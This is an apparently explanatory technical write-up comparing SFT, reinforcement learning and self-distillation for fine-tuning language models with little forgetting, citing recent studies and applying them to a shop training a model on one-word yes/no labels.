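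RL tends to change the model less than SFT because it builds on answers the model already gives, while SFT trains the model toward whatever labels it is given. But when Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than with RL. RL's advantage therefore came from which answers the network learned, and SFT could gain the same advantage with suitable labels.

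*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes most of RL's advantage to on-policy data. SFT on answers that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch could be enough to reduce forgetting, and is more efficient than generating them at every step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference by which answers the loss averages over. SFT averages over the training data, so even an answer to which the model assigns very low probability affects training, whereas RL averages over the model's own answers, so one it would never write has no effect.

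Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, report a more hopeful result for training on answers written in advance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on three versions of the same mathematics problems. Training on correct solutions that the model had written itself improved its mathematics and preserved its programming ability, while training on long solutions from another model caused the most forgetting. Across 23 other training sets, larger shifts in the model's probabilities went with more forgetting (rank correlation −0.85). The severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw might be due to the learning rate, since Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate removed it in one of Chen's ordinary SFT experiments.

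### Self-distillation

RL needs a program that can score answers, but many datasets have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy training from such examples by using the same model twice. The "teacher" sees the question and the example answer, while the "student" sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The objective is

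loss = average, over the student's answers, of log [P(answer | question) / P(answer | question, example)]

This is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. In practice, the divergence in the other direction, still measured on the student's answers, gave better results. The teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's during training.

The method should disturb the model less because the teacher's wording of the new answer is roughly what the model would have used, which keeps the gradients small. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them when given the example. The teacher, which is the same model given the example, was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained on the examples by SFT was 1.26 nats from it.

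*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) supports this with a theory in which a model solves a problem by following a path through a graph. In this theory, SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a small part of the graph. Real models are much more complicated, so the theory shows how the effect could arise but not how large it is.

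Joshi and colleagues make the main objection. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B after choosing the settings for each by the joint score:

| New task | SFT: gain / loss on earlier abilities | Self-distillation: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On chemistry and tool use, the net results of self-distillation and SFT differ by only 0.6 points, so on-policy data isn't necessary for learning with little forgetting. On the bar exam, however, self-distillation gained more and lost less. With at most 3 points of forgetting allowed, it gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, although a bad one could still cause a lot of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tried twice as many settings for self-distillation, which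 favoured it slightly.

Self-distillation works less well when the model is small or the material is new. Koh and colleagues found that, in models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, self-distillation raised the average score on new tasks from 34.2 to 44.1, while SFT raised it to 52.2. Self-distillation preserved slightly more of the earlier abilities. Small models often rewrote the examples badly, so Koh and colleagues had a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrite them and kept only the rewrites with the right final answer. Training on these rewrites raised the new-task average to 56.4 and lowered the average on earlier abilities by only about a point.

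Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness with news from after the models' original training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48.3 per cent of the questions correctly after SFT but only 5.8 per cent after self-distillation. A model that doesn't know the news writes wrong answers, and the teacher's corrections to those answers don't help much. The self-distilled model forgot very little, mainly because it had learned so little.

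Combining the methods doesn't remove the trade-off either. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 4 billion weights on about 2,000 questions and answers per subject. They rewrote the answers in the model's own style and added on-policy distillation. This raised scores for following instructions by about a tenth compared with SFT, but recovered only part of the drop SFT had caused. It also needed a separate model to merge the answers and several more to judge them.

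### On-policy training when the answer is one word

Most of the case for on-policy data depends on a good answer having many possible wordings. The shop's answer is one word, so if the label is "no", neither RL nor self-distillation can produce a wording more familiar to the model.

RL would still change how much each case counts. Suppose the model picks "yes" or "no" at random according to its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for the right word. If q is the probability of the right word, the average reward is q. Its slope with respect to the score is q(1 − q), whereas the push from SFT is 1 − q:

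| Probability of the right word, q | Push from SFT | Push from simple RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

RL updates the model most on cases where it is undecided and hardly at all on cases where it is confidently wrong. This would limit the harm from careless labels, but it would also slow the model's learning from the polite, irrelevant replies that the shop most wants it to reject.

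Self-distillation would change even less. A teacher that has just seen the label "no" will probably answer "no" with a probability close to 1, so its target is almost the same as the label. Zhu and colleagues' method works directly on the given answer instead of one the student writes, but it would probably give nearly the same target here.

On-policy training has more room to help if the model reasons before its verdict. Martin and Roger used RL to reward correct verdicts reached after reasoning. A model trained with one-token SFT did about as well when they let it reason after training, and SFT followed by RL gave the best results. They hadn't tuned the RL carefully, and they tested general abilities only after the one-token training.

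More simply, the shop could ask its model to explain each of the staff member's verdicts in the model's own words, then train it on those explanations. The shop would need to read a sample of them before training, because a model can write a plausible reason for a verdict that came from an unwritten house rule.

If the targets remain single words, on-policy text is more useful as replay. The shop could have the original model answer 300 general requests and use a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to those answers, with equal weight on the labels and the replay. It should leave one kind of request, such as writing apologies, out of the replay and test the model on it afterwards, to see whether the penalty protects more than the requests it covered. None of these studies tests the combination on 300 one-word labels, so the shop should also run the same training without replay to see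 whether replay makes a difference.
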